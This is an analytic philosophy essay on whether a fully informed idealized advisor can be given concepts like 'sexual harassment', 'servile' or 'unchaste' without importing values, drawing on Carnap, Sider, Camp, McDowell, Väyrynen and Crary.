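A concept on its own, such as "planet" or "sexual harassment", can't be true or false, but claims that use it can. People claim that a concept has instances, that a particular case is one of them, and often that the instances share a cause. Someone who says that Carmita Wood left Cornell because of sexual harassment implies that some men make unwelcome sexual advances to women at work and that a professor there did this to Wood. The speaker may add that such men do it because their position protects them. Each of these claims is true or false, and an advisor with full information would know which.

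Some of these claims, such as the claim that a single crude joke is sexual harassment, seem to depend on a choice of words. Theodore Sider's *Substantivity in Feminist Metaphysics* (2017) offers a test for such cases. People could have given a word other meanings that would do its job equally well. If a sentence is true on some of those meanings and false on others, the question it answers is not substantive. "Pluto is not a planet" fails this test because astronomers could have drawn the line elsewhere, while "At least one planet orbits the sun" passes because Jupiter is a planet on all of those meanings. Similarly, whether one crude joke is harassment may partly depend on how people decide to use the word. But the professor's treatment of Wood would count as harassment on any reasonable definition, so the claim that he harassed her is as factual as the claim that at least one planet orbits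 the sun.

Suppose two people agree about every claim of this kind, but one thinks about office life in terms of harassment and the other in terms of manners and personalities. The second person uses the word "harassment" only when someone asks him whether a case qualifies. He has no false beliefs, and he may be just as well informed. It is harder to say whether he is missing anything and, if so, whether what he is missing is a truth.

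### What remains after the claims

On one view, someone who adopts a different frame has only made a different practical choice. *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (Carnap, 1950) discusses whether abstract things such as numbers exist. It distinguishes questions asked within a linguistic framework, which is a system of terms with rules for using them, from questions about the framework as a whole. Within the framework of numbers, one can prove that some prime number is greater than a hundred. Within the framework of physical things, one can investigate whether King Arthur lived. But if two philosophers disagree about whether numbers exist at all, Carnap could not think of any evidence that both would accept as relevant. He concluded that they face a practical decision about whether to use number language. He held that accepting a framework is "not an assertion", so it is neither true nor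 false, only more or less useful.

Carnap did not think the choice of a framework was arbitrary, because how well a framework serves a purpose is a factual question. Physicists use three coordinates for space because this suits what people observe. If balls really did move out of sealed boxes at séances, Carnap says, it might be advisable to use four.

The same is true of concepts for office life. Suppose an employer has records of 40 women who received advances from men at work, and 11 of them resigned within a year. If he calls all the advances "flirting", he can say only that about 28 per cent of these women resign. But suppose 20 of the women welcomed the advances, and one of them resigned, while the other 20 found the advances unwelcome, and ten of them resigned. If he distinguishes unwelcome advances from welcome ones, he finds resignation rates of 50 per cent and 5 per cent. The second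 way of sorting predicts resignations better, and an advisor with full information would know this fact, as well as how well every other concept serves every other purpose. On Carnap's view, however, no such fact establishes that the employer should care about resignations.

Carnap mentions in a note that W. V. Quine rejected his distinction because Quine saw no sharp boundary between accepting a way of talking and accepting an assertion made in it. Bird (2003) reports in *Carnap's internal and external questions* that most philosophers believe Quine refuted Carnap, but he thinks Carnap's central points survive. Quine's criticism is especially plausible for interpretive concepts, because people who introduce one usually introduce a theory with it. A doctor who starts using the name of a supposed disease has already accepted that the disease exists. It is also unclear how far Carnap's view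 applies to single concepts, because he was writing about whole systems and philosophers still disagree about what he meant by a framework. *Carnapian frameworks* discusses Matti Eklund's influential reading, on which a framework is just a natural language such as English. On that reading, "sexual harassment" would be one phrase within a framework that Wood already had.

Sider thinks people can have entirely true beliefs and still get something wrong. In *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), he imagines a universe full of fluid, red in one half and blue in the other. The people who encounter it ignore this boundary and divide the universe along a diagonal instead, calling everything on one side "bred" and everything on the other "rue". Their beliefs are true, since the regions they call bred are bred, yet it is very hard not to think they are making a mistake. Sider says they have the wrong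 concepts, because theirs don't match the structure of the world. They fail to carve nature at its joints, in a phrase that goes back to Plato. A clerk who kept an accurate record of her "blurks", the remarks made on Tuesdays and the touches from people born in Ohio, would be in a similar position.

Sider believes the most fundamental concepts belong to physics, logic and mathematics, but he argues in his later paper that social concepts can also match the world's structure if they help to explain causes and effects. This holds even though people created the things these concepts describe, since an accurate account of a society has to mention whatever its members have created. The concept of sexual harassment could qualify despite the many physical forms harassment takes, because one can define it by its causes and effects. If harassment, defined this way, explains why women leave their jobs,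 the man who thinks only about manners is missing part of how his office works.

If Sider is right, there are also truths about which concepts match the world's structure, and an advisor with full information would know them, which would be an advantage over Carnap's view. But knowing that a concept is good is different from thinking with it, and there may be more than one good concept. Richardson, in *The Metaphysics of gender is (Relatively) substantial*, describes a worry raised by Elizabeth Barnes and Mari Mikkola that there may be several equally natural gender kinds. Something similar could be true of the clerk's office. "Sexual harassment", "abuse of authority" and "sex discrimination" pick out overlapping sets of events, and each probably explains something the others do not. Sider's view rules out "blurk", but it may not determine which of these three concepts her advisor should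 start from.

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp is more concerned with frames than with single concepts. In *Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding* (2019), she says that people organize what they know about a subject in two main ways. They find some features more prominent, so they notice and recall them first, and they treat some as more central, so they use them to explain the rest. Donald Trump's hair may be very prominent in someone's thinking about him without explaining anything. Camp calls knowledge organized in this way a "characterization" and uses "frame" for the slogan, picture or metaphor that prompts people to think this way. A frame in her sense can contain a true statement, such as her example that Barack Obama's middle name is Hussein, which people have used to suggest much more than it states.

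Camp therefore assesses frames by how apt they are, not just by whether they are true. An apt frame sorts things according to how their features are actually distributed, and it helps people take in new information, predict events and act effectively. A frame can fail in all these ways without containing a false statement.

Critics might accept that ordinary people need frames, because their attention is limited and their information incomplete, but doubt that anyone with all the facts would, including an idealized advisor. Camp replies that the world is too complicated for a single system of classification to capture every pattern in it. Scientists in different fields sort the same things differently because they want to explain different patterns, and something may count as a single feature in one system but not in another. So even people who had "all the facts" would need several perspectives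 to state and explain them. Camp adds that believing a feature is central differs from organizing one's thinking around it. Someone who thinks that way can explain new cases and say what would follow if something changed, while someone who only has the belief may just be repeating a formula. Railton's advisor, with his unlimited powers of thought, could presumably think in any of these ways, but Camp's first point still applies to him because he has to use some perspective when he forms a wish.

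Camp's standard excludes many bad frames, but a frame can be accurate and useful and still be bad. Suppose the clerk's supervisor sorts the women in his office by how badly they need the job. He notices debts and sick children first, and he predicts very accurately who will keep quiet. His frame is apt for his purposes, tracks real differences between the women, and might even be an excellent guide to why they stay silent. We can't explain what is wrong with it without criticizing his purposes.

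Nelson Goodman went further than Camp and treated truth as only one part of what makes a description right. In his best-known argument for this, he calls something "grue" if someone first observes it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore seems to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although these predict different colours for emeralds first observed after that date. People must already favour "green" as a way of sorting before they can learn anything from the evidence. In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), Goodman held that such categories are right or wrong rather than true or false, and that their rightness depends largely on how well they fit with one another and with established practice. In a passage that Camp quotes,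 Catherine Elgin, Goodman's later co-author, makes the related point that even a long list of justified true beliefs about some phenomena would not amount to a scientific understanding of them.

Goodman's argument shows that evidence alone cannot determine which concepts are right. But fit with practice is an awkward standard for interpretive concepts, which people often introduce because established practice is at fault. In 1974, "flirting" fitted well with how people at Cornell talked and behaved, while "sexual harassment" did not fit at all. Goodman allowed for new categories, since practices change and people sometimes have good reason to revise them. A defender could say that the new concept fitted better with what Wood and the other women had experienced, but would then have to explain why their experience should count for more than everyone else's habits, which "rightness" does not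 explain.

### Four cases

The table below applies the same test to two concepts and two frames. For each, it lists some claims that people make with it, how well those claims hold up, and what remains after someone has accepted or rejected them.

| Concept or frame | Truth-apt claims | How they fare | What is left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sexual harassment" | Some men make unwelcome advances to women at work; the professor did so to Wood; such men share a cause, their protected position | The first two are true, the third partly true | Whether to start from this kind of conduct when thinking about an office |
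| "Drapetomania" | A mental disease makes enslaved people flee; those who flee have it; a physician can prevent it | All false | Whether flight or slavery is the problem |
| "The personal is political" | Laws, wages and customs help to cause troubles that people consider private | True of many troubles, not of all | Whether to look for such causes first |
| "Life is a journey" | Literally, a life is a trip; less literally, people have aims, and some choices close off others | The first is false, the others mostly true | Whether to judge a life by where it is heading |

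The weakest claim about sexual harassment is the one about its cause. A professor's position may protect him, but men also harass colleagues they have no authority over, so position cannot be the whole explanation. The concept can still be useful. Doctors once thought of fever as a disease and now think of it as a symptom with many causes, but they still take patients' temperatures. If the causes of harassment are just as varied, the concept explains less than its defenders hoped, but it is still true that the professor harassed Wood.

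In 1851, the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright coined "drapetomania", from the Greek for "runaway" and "madness", as the name of a disease that supposedly made enslaved people flee. He thought masters caused it by treating people cruelly or as equals, and he recommended whipping those who seemed discontented without cause. The disease did not exist; people fled because they were enslaved. Carnap remarks that a superstition or myth is a false statement made within a framework, not a bad choice of framework, and Cartwright's diagnosis fits this description.

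The case also helps with a problem that Barnes raises for Sider. If a concept is good because of the causal relations it describes, someone could defend almost any cluster of concepts by asserting that the things they describe cause one another. Cartwright did this when he claimed that masters who were too familiar caused madness, and that madness caused flight. Sider answers that the alleged causal relations may not exist, and in this case they did not. But one of Cartwright's predictions might have come true, since fewer people may have fled from less cruel masters. A false diagnosis can lead to correct predictions, so someone who defends a concept by what it predicts should also check whether it gives the right explanation.

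A slaveholder could reject Cartwright's diagnosis of drapetomania and keep part of his outlook. He could admit that people fled because they wanted to be free, and still regard flight as the problem and slavery as the normal background. He would then have no false belief about why they fled. The facts about drapetomania refute the diagnosis, but they don't show him that he is wrong to see flight this way.

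Edmund White's narrator, who thinks of homosexuality as a sickness, is in a similar position. That concept also involved factual claims, including that homosexual men were generally disturbed. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker reported that experts could not tell 30 homosexual men from 30 heterosexual men from their personality test results. An advisor who knew such results would have little reason to think of the boy's desires as symptoms. So facts could show the concept to be mistaken, in the sense that they could refute the claims people make with it. They would be a weaker objection to someone who called homosexuality a sickness merely to express disapproval.

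Carol Hanisch's 1970 essay "The Personal Is Political" defended consciousness-raising groups against other activists, who dismissed them as therapy. She replied that the problems women described in these groups were political and that women could solve them only by acting together. This includes the factual claim that laws, wages and customs partly shape housework, sex and marriage, which is true in many cases. For example, whether an unhappy wife can leave her husband depends on what she could earn and on the terms of a divorce. But if "the personal is political" means that every private trouble has mainly political causes, it is false. The slogan might have led Wendy Sanford to ask why new mothers were so isolated, but not to the physiological causes of her despair.

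The slogan is more useful as advice to look for political causes before blaming oneself. This advice is neither true nor false, but it can be good or bad, and it will be better in a society where many private troubles have political causes. Following it is also different from holding a belief. Camp and Flores, in *That's All You Really Are*, argue that beliefs alone do not explain how people think about social groups, because frames also guide what people notice and how they interpret it. A woman might accept every statistic about housework and still ask what is wrong with her whenever she is exhausted. Her advisor could know the same statistics and have the same habit.

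Facts help least in evaluating the metaphor "life is a journey". Nobody believes it literally, so nobody gives it up on learning that it is literally false. Almost everyone already accepts the true claims it suggests, that people have aims and that some choices rule out others. But the metaphor can affect what someone wants. Suppose a woman spends three years caring for her dying father. An advisor who thinks of her life as a journey may see those years as a delay and wish that she had hired a nurse, while one who thinks of it as a series of seasons, each with its own work, may see nothing to regret. Both could be right about her career, her father and her feelings.

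A metaphor of this kind can fit one life better than another. It suits someone training to be a surgeon better than someone content to go on living as she does, and that difference is a matter of fact. But a person can also change to fit the metaphor. In *Stories and Selves*, Camp says that people use stories both to make sense of past events and as templates for what to do next. If a contented woman starts to think of her life as a journey, she may choose a destination, and the metaphor will then fit her better than before.

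### Concepts that become true when people adopt them

Ian Hacking called this kind of change the looping effect. People, unlike quarks, can learn how others classify them and change as a result. Experts may then have to revise the classification to fit the changed people, who may change again. One of Hacking's main examples is multiple personality. In the early 1970s, patients with this diagnosis typically had two or three personalities, and by his account the average was seventeen within about a decade. Hacking thought patients had partly learned how to have the disorder from their doctors and popular accounts of earlier cases.

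Hacking also distinguished constructing an idea from constructing an object, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Metaphysics* explains. People construct every idea in the ordinary sense that they teach it to one another and revise it over time, which doesn't affect whether the things it describes already existed. But if Hacking is right about multiple personality, that idea also helped produce the patients it described.

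Claims made with a concept can also become false because people adopt the concept. Psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a disorder, but many of the people they classified organized openly as homosexuals and campaigned against the diagnosis. These cheerful campaigners did not seem to confirm what psychiatrists believed the way a frightened patient who hid his desires might have.

Only some facts about sexual harassment depend on the concept in this way. The professor touched Wood against her will, and she left because of him, whatever anyone called it. But the claim that a harassed woman can use her employer's complaints procedure became true only because enough people adopted the concept. Wood's advisor would have been mistaken to believe it in 1974.

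This makes it difficult to say that a fully informed advisor already "knows" such a concept applies. Suppose a man drinks more than he should, and his advisor is considering whether he is an alcoholic, in the sense of someone who cannot stop after one drink. If the man comes to think of himself as an alcoholic, he may stop trying to limit himself after the first glass, and it will then be true that he can't stop. If he thinks of himself as someone with a bad habit, he may learn to stop at two, and it will be false that he is an alcoholic. Either description would be correct if he adopted it, but neither is correct yet. For many real drinkers, what they call themselves probably makes little difference.

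His advisor can know all of this, including what would follow if the man adopted either description. If full information includes the future, he even knows which one the man will adopt. But he can't work out from this which one to want. Fred's advisor can base his wish on which box holds the diamond, because the diamond is there whatever Fred thinks. The drinker's advisor has to decide what he wants before he can say which description he would like to be true.

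Idealizing the man adds a further complication, because the advisor is supposed to be an improved version of him. If a designer gives the advisor the concept of alcoholism and he applies it to himself, he may become a person who cannot stop after one drink. What he then knows about himself is true, but it may not be true of the actual man, who has never thought of himself as an alcoholic. Railton's separation of the advisor (A+) from the actual man (A) helps, but A+ would have to remember that his own experience is a poor guide to A's position.

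Sider could reply that none of this makes the facts less objective, because kinds that people have made are still real once they exist. That is true of past and present kinds, and an advisor today can know that complaints procedures exist and that women use them. But the reply gives him no guidance about kinds that will exist only if people adopt the concept. *Mind Independence, Realism and Reality* suggests that what counts as a joint in nature might itself depend partly on people. If so, the advisor could not find out which concept the man should adopt by consulting the world's structure, because part of that structure would depend on the man's choice.

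## Can a value-laden concept be supplied without its values?

Like "servile", "alcoholic" is a thick concept, because people who call a man an alcoholic usually describe his drinking and suggest that something is wrong with it. Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in 1985. Thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong", by contrast, evaluate something but give little idea of what it is like. In an example from Kirchin's *Thick Evaluation* (2017), someone who hears that it would be wrong to walk along a cliff edge learns only that she has a reason not to. If she hears that the edge is dangerous, she also learns that it may be high or crumbling.

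Suppose a designer wants the deferential wife's advisor to have the concept "servile". If he can separate the description from the criticism, he can give the advisor only the description, without importing any values. If he can't, he must either withhold the concept or give the advisor an attitude that the wife doesn't have.

### Whether thick concepts have parts

Separabilists think that a thick concept combines a description and an evaluation, which can be separated at least in principle. R. M. Hare defended a view of this kind in *The Language of Morals* (1952). On the simplest version, to call someone servile is to say that she habitually puts another person's wishes before her own, and to criticize her for it. A designer who accepted this view could teach the advisor the description without the evaluation.

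Simon Blackburn thinks people need to separate a concept's description from its evaluation to criticize concepts they dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives his example of "cute" applied to grown women. On his account, men who use the word this way are responding with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To object, a critic must first identify the appearance and then ask whether it deserves admiration.

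Inseparabilists, including John McDowell, Williams and Kirchin, deny that thick concepts have such parts. Kirchin dislikes even the suggestion that these concepts mix evaluation with something else. He thinks "wicked" is as evaluative as "bad", just more specific.

Kirchin's view seems to rule out adding a thick concept without its values, but his idea of what counts as evaluative is unusually broad. For him, an evaluative concept need not express approval or disapproval every time someone uses it, and it can express approval in one case and disapproval in another. He counts "macabre" as evaluative and suggests that even "similar" and "relevant" may be. If so, no designer could keep evaluative concepts out of a knowledge clause, since even Brandt's requires relevant information (though Brandt tried to define relevance causally). But a designer could still add "servile" without making the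 advisor think less of the wife, because on Kirchin's view using an evaluative concept need not express disapproval.

### McDowell's disentangling argument

The best-known argument against separating the parts comes from a 1981 paper by McDowell and concerns a concept's extension, the set of things the concept applies to. In outline, it runs as follows.

1. If a thick concept consisted of an evaluation and a value-free description with the same extension, someone could learn exactly what the concept applies to without understanding the evaluation.
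2. Nobody could learn this without understanding the evaluation.
3. Therefore, a thick concept does not consist of an evaluation and a value-free description with the same extension.

The first premise seems safe, because if the description alone picked out the right things, a learner could rely on it and ignore the rest. To support the second, McDowell asks us to imagine an outsider to a close-knit community that has its own conception of some virtue. An outsider to the concept "cruel", for example, might memorize that it applies to leaving a child alone in the dark, joking at a funeral, and working a horse until it drops. Without any idea of what is bad about these acts, they might still not know whether ignoring a friend's letter is cruel. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, explains that McDowell draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's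 discussion of rules in this argument. Any list of examples can be continued in many ways, and people who continue it in the same way may do so only because the same things matter to them.

The second premise is open to doubt, however. People talked about water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is H2O. Similarly, a value-free description might fit all and only cruel acts, although nobody has found it. Railton's advisor, who has every fact, would know this description if it existed. McDowell's argument therefore needs the stronger claim that cruel acts share no value-free pattern. People's failure to find one is some evidence for this claim, but it doesn't prove it.

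Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka have a better reply. They accept the second premise but deny that a separabilist needs the kind of description McDowell attacks. On their analysis of "distributively just", a just distribution is good because of certain features of how it shares things out, which the analysis doesn't specify. Someone who understands the analysis perfectly but doesn't know which features make a distribution good can't pick out the just ones. The concept still has a descriptive part and an evaluative part, but the descriptive part alone covers too many distributions, and the evaluation narrows them down.

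"Servile" fits this pattern quite well. A mother who gets up four times a night for her baby puts someone else's wishes before her own, and hardly anyone calls her servile. On an analysis like Elstein and Hurka's, a servile person defers in some way that makes her deference bad, and people who apply the word have to judge which ways of deferring are bad. If this is right, McDowell has shown that an outsider needs to understand the evaluation, but not that the concept has no parts.

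This reply defends separabilism, but it gives the designer less than he wanted. If he removes the evaluation from "servile", the remaining description, "puts someone else's wishes before her own", applies to the mother as much as to the wife. The advisor would gain only a cruder concept than "servile". With other concepts, the designer may not get a value-free description at all. Elstein and Hurka analyse a courageous act as accepting harm or risk for the sake of goods that outweigh it. A designer can drop the verdict that such acts are good, but the advisor still has to judge which goals are worth the risk.

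An advisor who knows a lot about other people can get around this problem by learning which kinds of deference Thomas Hill considers bad, and then using "servile" roughly as Hill does. Hill's objection to certain kinds of deference is an ordinary fact about him, so any full-information clause would include it. The advisor needs to know Hill's values but doesn't have to share them.

### Whether the criticism is part of the meaning

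Most people on both sides of this debate assume that the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning. Pekka Väyrynen thinks speakers usually only convey it. If a host says that some of the guests have left, his listeners will assume that others are still there, but "some" doesn't mean "not all", and he can add without contradiction that everyone has gone. Väyrynen thinks the criticism people convey with "lewd" also arises from how they use the word in conversation.

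Eklund (2014), in *Thickness and Evaluation*, sets out Väyrynen's two main arguments. One is that speakers can cancel the evaluation. It seems acceptable to say that, whether or not Madonna's show is lewd, it is not bad in any way related to its sexual explicitness. It would be much odder to say that someone is a bachelor but not a man.

The other argument concerns people who reject the prudish attitudes they associate with "lewd". They won't call the show lewd, but they also avoid asking whether it is lewd or saying that it isn't. If the criticism were simply part of the word's meaning, they should be happy to deny that the show is lewd, just as someone who doesn't believe in witches will deny that her neighbour is one. They seem to avoid the word because using it at all suggests an attitude they don't have.

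The evidence is less favourable to Väyrynen's view with other words. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it sounds contradictory to say that making fun of an insecure person is cruel but not bad in any way. Brent Kyle offers another explanation of why people avoid a word like "chaste" even in denials. Saying that Isolde isn't chaste suggests that she is unchaste, and people who reject the concept don't want to suggest that either. Väyrynen's view therefore seems more convincing for "lewd", which many people already distrust, than for "cruel". "Servile" is probably in between.

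In *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, Väyrynen also explains, without appealing to values, why descriptions so often fail to settle what a thick concept applies to. A selfish person puts her own interests ahead of a greater benefit to others, but the meaning of "selfish" doesn't specify how much greater that benefit has to be. Most people don't think it is selfish to spend £100 on shoes instead of giving the money to famine relief, but they can coherently wonder whether it is. "Tall" leaves a similar gap, because a woman may count as tall among ballerinas but not among basketball players, and nobody concludes from this that "tall" contains a hidden evaluation.

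If Väyrynen is right, the designer can add the concept of servility without the criticism. The advisor isn't talking to anyone, so the attitudes that speakers convey in conversation need not affect what he wants. But to judge whether someone is servile, the advisor has to compare her with other people. The meaning of the word doesn't determine which people, so the designer would still influence the result by choosing them. The wife in Hill's example might not stand out as servile in a town where nearly every wife defers to her husband, although she would among couples who decide things together.

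Eklund also points out that Väyrynen's arguments concern words, and so leave open whether people need certain values to find some of the properties those words name. People without those values could still use the words, just as someone who overhears a conversation about Bob can talk about Bob without having met him. If servility is such a property, an advisor without the relevant values could master the word and still depend on other people to show him what it refers to.

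### Three ways of supplying a concept

"Supplying a concept" can mean at least three things, with different risks of importing values. Suppose the clerk's family cares a great deal about women's honour. Her uncles would say that her supervisor dishonoured her when he touched her, and would want her to leave the job and tell nobody.

The designer could report this to the clerk's advisor. The advisor would then know what her uncles would say about the incident, what they would want, and how they would treat her if she complained. These are facts about her uncles, and an advisor of Railton's kind would already know them. They might well affect his wish, since a complaint could estrange her from her family. But he could know them all without any idea of what her uncles think she has lost.

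The designer could instead give the advisor full competence with the concept but no commitment to it. The advisor would then understand what honour is supposed to be and why its loss matters to people who care about it. He could tell whether some new event, such as a rumour about her at work, would also count as a dishonour. He still wouldn't think the clerk had lost anything of value.

Lastly, the designer could make the advisor endorse the concept. The advisor would then believe that the clerk has been dishonoured, and this belief would give him a reason to want her to keep quiet. If she doesn't share her uncles' values, the designer has imported a value on any account.

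Nobody doubts that people can report how others use a value-laden concept, or that they can endorse one. The more controversial claim is that people can apply such a concept without sharing its evaluation. McDowell's argument doesn't rule this out, because it shows at most that a person has to understand the evaluation to apply the concept, and people can understand an evaluation they don't share.

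In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Bernard Williams describes a sympathetic observer, such as an anthropologist, who lives among people whose thick concepts are unfamiliar to her. She can learn to follow their use of a concept and anticipate how they will apply it to new cases without adopting their values as her own. Williams agrees with McDowell that to do this she has to see in imagination why the concept matters to the people who use it, and can't just treat it as an odd way of sorting neutral facts.

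Many people who give up a religion are in a similar position. A woman whose mother taught her to dress modestly may have rejected the idea long ago but still know immediately which of this year's dresses her mother would call immodest. This kind of understanding doesn't require having once held the value. Williams's anthropologist never held the values in question, and neither do novelists who write convincing characters from societies unlike their own. People can also despise a value and understand it well enough to argue about it. Väyrynen mentions Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic*, who is contemptuous of justice but clearly disagrees with its admirers about the same thing.

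It is less clear that the anthropologist can make judgements with the concept herself. Williams compares her to an outsider who knows a school's slang, which only members of the school are allowed to use. The outsider can't properly call a building by its slang name, but when a pupil uses the name to say where a friend is, the outsider can report what the pupil said and add that it was true. Similarly, the anthropologist can agree that her hosts have applied their concept correctly without being willing to apply it herself. An advisor with this sort of competence would know that the clerk is dishonoured by her uncles' standards, but he would need some other reason to want anything because of it.

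The advisor may also find it harder than the anthropologist to avoid adopting the values. If he follows Brandt's procedure and repeatedly pictures how dishonour looks to people who care about it, he may start to care about it too. Anthropologists sometimes come to share their hosts' outlook. A designer who wants the advisor to be able to use the concept without endorsing its values would therefore have to limit how the advisor practises using it, which Brandt's clause doesn't do.

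Competence alone would help some people more than others. Carmita Wood found the professor's behaviour demeaning. An advisor who shared her feelings and also understood the concept of sexual harassment could see that her objection applied to the whole pattern of the professor's conduct, and could want her to complain because of values she already had. The deferential wife has no such objection. Her advisor could learn to identify servile acts as reliably as Hill does, find that she acts this way all day, and still want her to continue. Changing what the advisor wants would require giving him something like the appreciation of her equal worth that Superson requires, which means supplying endorsement as well as competence.

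### What people without the values might miss

Everything so far assumes that someone can know the relevant facts about a person's situation before deciding how to evaluate them. Crary (2018), in *The methodological is political*, argues that this assumption is wrong about sexism. She thinks some facts about women's lives are visible only to people who approach them with certain ethical concerns. She doesn't deny that these facts are objective. On her view, which builds on McDowell's, a change in what a person feels can itself be an improvement in what she is able to know.

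Crary's main example is sexual harassment. She complains that Fricker, who discusses Wood's case at length, never asks why "harassment" was the right word for what the women in Farley's group had experienced. People already used the word for other things, such as the way police treated young black people. Jean Grimshaw, whom Crary quotes, described the new term in 1986 as a proposal to see certain kinds of sexual attention as similarly intrusive and coercive. People who accepted the proposal both noticed this similarity and condemned the attention, and Grimshaw thought these two functions of the word were inseparable.

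Crary finds a fuller account in Catharine MacKinnon's *Sexual Harassment of Working Women* (1979). In one of MacKinnon's cases, a supervisor regularly told a woman that he wanted sexual contact with her, touched her behind, remarked on her clothes and implied that she was "loose". When MacKinnon wrote, many people considered such behaviour a mild annoyance at worst. She pointed out that women earned less than men and worked in separate, lower-ranking jobs. They were less likely to be believed if they complained, and less able to survive losing their jobs if the complaint failed. Crary claims that people can see the supervisor's behaviour as threatening only if they appreciate how vulnerable these conditions made the woman, and that a neutral observer would see just an unpleasant man and a series of remarks.

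The most promising reply is to distinguish discovering a fact from justifying a belief in it. A doctor who lost a child to a rare disease may be the first to notice its early signs in her patients, because she is afraid of finding them. Her colleagues can check her records without sharing her grief. Similarly, feminist concerns may have led MacKinnon to look at wages, job segregation and what happened to complaints together, but an economist without those concerns could confirm what she found. He could also confirm that a secretary who refused her supervisor had more to lose than a man in the same office would.

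Crary finds a related view in Jason Stanley's *How Propaganda Works* (2015). Stanley allows people to use emotive and partisan methods against an ideology, but only as temporary tools for clearing the way to a more neutral debate. Crary objects that the neutral debate would lack the perspective from which the abuse is visible. The reply about discovery and justification is more modest than Stanley's view as Crary describes it. The reply is only that people can accept MacKinnon's findings without sharing her concerns, not that those concerns are irrational or suspect.

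This reply seems largely right about the facts that MacKinnon cites. The supervisor who sorts the women in his office by how badly they need the job also supports it. He understands their vulnerability better than most feminists could, because he depends on it, and he knows which remarks will frighten whom. So a person can see that conduct is threatening without having any of the concerns that Crary thinks necessary. She could answer that he sees opportunities and not abuses. This is true, but the disagreement is then about whether the wrongness of what he does is one of the facts he is missing. Critics who think there are no such moral facts will say that he lacks only a decent attitude.

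The reply has a limit, because people often dismiss evidence about things they don't care about. A manager who thinks of groping as a joke may never read the wage statistics, or may read them without seeing what they have to do with the joke. So actual people may need the right concerns to be justified as well as to make discoveries. But an advisor with full information and sound reasoning already has the statistics and can work out how they bear on the clerk's position, whatever he cares about.

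If ethical concern only helps people discover facts, an advisor who receives every fact directly can do without it, and a knowledge clause limited to facts leaves out nothing he could have learned. If Crary is right, a designer who keeps that concern out of the advisor also keeps him from knowing some of the facts. Being fully informed would then require a certain ethical outlook. Giving the advisor that outlook would correct a kind of blindness, though it could still import a value, since the clerk may not share the outlook.

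### "Servile", "unchaste" and "dishonoured"

Crary's argument would help a designer justify giving the wife's advisor a feminist outlook, but defenders of traditional morality can argue the same way. They can say that only people who value modesty can see what a young woman loses when she sleeps with a man she won't marry, and that a neutral observer sees only two adults enjoying themselves. The clerk's uncles can say the same about honour. Crary advises people to explore ethically loaded perspectives and adopt them "where appropriate", and she denies that any algorithm could replace this judgement. This is reasonable advice for a critic of society, but the designer of an idealization has to decide which perspectives are appropriate before the advisor forms any wish, and the wish will reflect that decision.

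The same difficulty arises for any rule that lets the designer add "servile", because the rule must also apply to "unchaste" and "dishonoured", which likewise describe a person's conduct or position and imply that something is wrong with it. Most readers who would welcome "servile" would not want an advisor to have the other two concepts, at least not with their usual values. But it is hard to state a rule about knowledge that gives this result.

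Adding only facts doesn't avoid the problem if facts can entail evaluations. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that they can. She says that if someone causes offence by showing a lack of respect, it would be inconsistent to deny that he is rude, and to call him rude is to criticize him. An advisor who knew the facts about the offence would then be committed to the criticism. A well-known reply, modelled on one of Hare's, applies her reasoning to concepts that many people reject. By that reasoning, an overt sexual display is lewd, and whatever is lewd is bad in a certain way, so anyone who accepts that a dance was an overt sexual display would have to condemn it, which is absurd. The reply is persuasive, and it shows that a designer who relies on Foot's argument to get "rude" or "servile" from the facts will also get "lewd" and "unchaste".

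A designer might try to be fair by adding no thick concepts and leaving each person with the ones she has. This rule treats "servile" and "unchaste" alike, but it is no more neutral than leaving the clerk with her own frame. If the clerk learned "dishonoured" from her uncles and never came across "harassment", her advisor would keep the first concept and could not gain the second. If the designer also removed the thick concepts the clerk already has, her advisor would lose "kind", "honest" and "brave" along with "dishonoured", and would no longer understand much of what she cares about.

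Reflection might remove some of her inherited concepts without the designer's help. Williams imagined a very traditional society whose members use only thick concepts and have never asked whether their way of life is good. He thought that if they began to ask this, they might lose some of their concepts and the knowledge they had expressed with them. An advisor with unlimited powers of thought would ask such questions about every concept he had. But he might not lose any of them, since he could give up the value and keep the concept, like the woman who can still tell what her mother would call immodest. And if reflection does destroy thick concepts, it could destroy "servile" as easily as "unchaste".

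It is fairer to give the advisor competence with all three concepts and have him endorse none of them. He could then consider the clerk as her uncles, a feminist and her priest would, and whichever concepts engaged with her own values would influence his wish. For Wood, "sexual harassment" would do so. But "unchaste" could do the same for a woman who already thinks that sex outside marriage is shameful and has never applied this to her own engagement. Her advisor might then want her to end the engagement, though the designer would have added no value that she didn't hold.

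A subjectivist can accept this result, because each woman's advisor has responded to her own values. Someone who thinks the first advisor has learned something and the second has been misled needs a reason to treat the two concepts differently. If the reason is that harassment really is wrong and sex before marriage is not, a designer who relies on it is assuming moral claims that the second woman rejects.

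## By what standard could some concepts be added and others left out?

A designer might be able to justify giving advisors the concept "sexual harassment" but not "unchaste" without making any claim about sex before marriage, because some concepts explain more than others, lead to better predictions, or better serve what people care about. The designer needs some reason for choosing, since an advisor with every possible concept would have "blurk", "golden boy" and "drapetomania" along with the useful ones.

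Philosophers call the deliberate assessment and revision of concepts conceptual engineering, and people usually do it for a purpose. In *Conceptual Evaluation*, Pérez Carballo mentions Sally Haslanger's proposal to use "woman" so that being a woman entails being subordinated in some way, which she thinks would serve legitimate political and theoretical purposes. He also mentions Philip Kitcher, who identified nine concepts of a biological species, each suited to different explanations. A campaigner or a biologist can state her purpose, but a designer who chose concepts for the clerk's advisor to further a political purpose would import a value unless the clerk shared that purpose.

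### Including every concept

The simplest rule is to give the advisor every concept and let him use the ones that connect with something he cares about and ignore the rest. Railton comes closest to this rule, since his advisor can form any concept. Carmita Wood's advisor would adopt "sexual harassment" at once, but the advisor of a woman who grew up ashamed of sex would adopt "unchaste" just as quickly.

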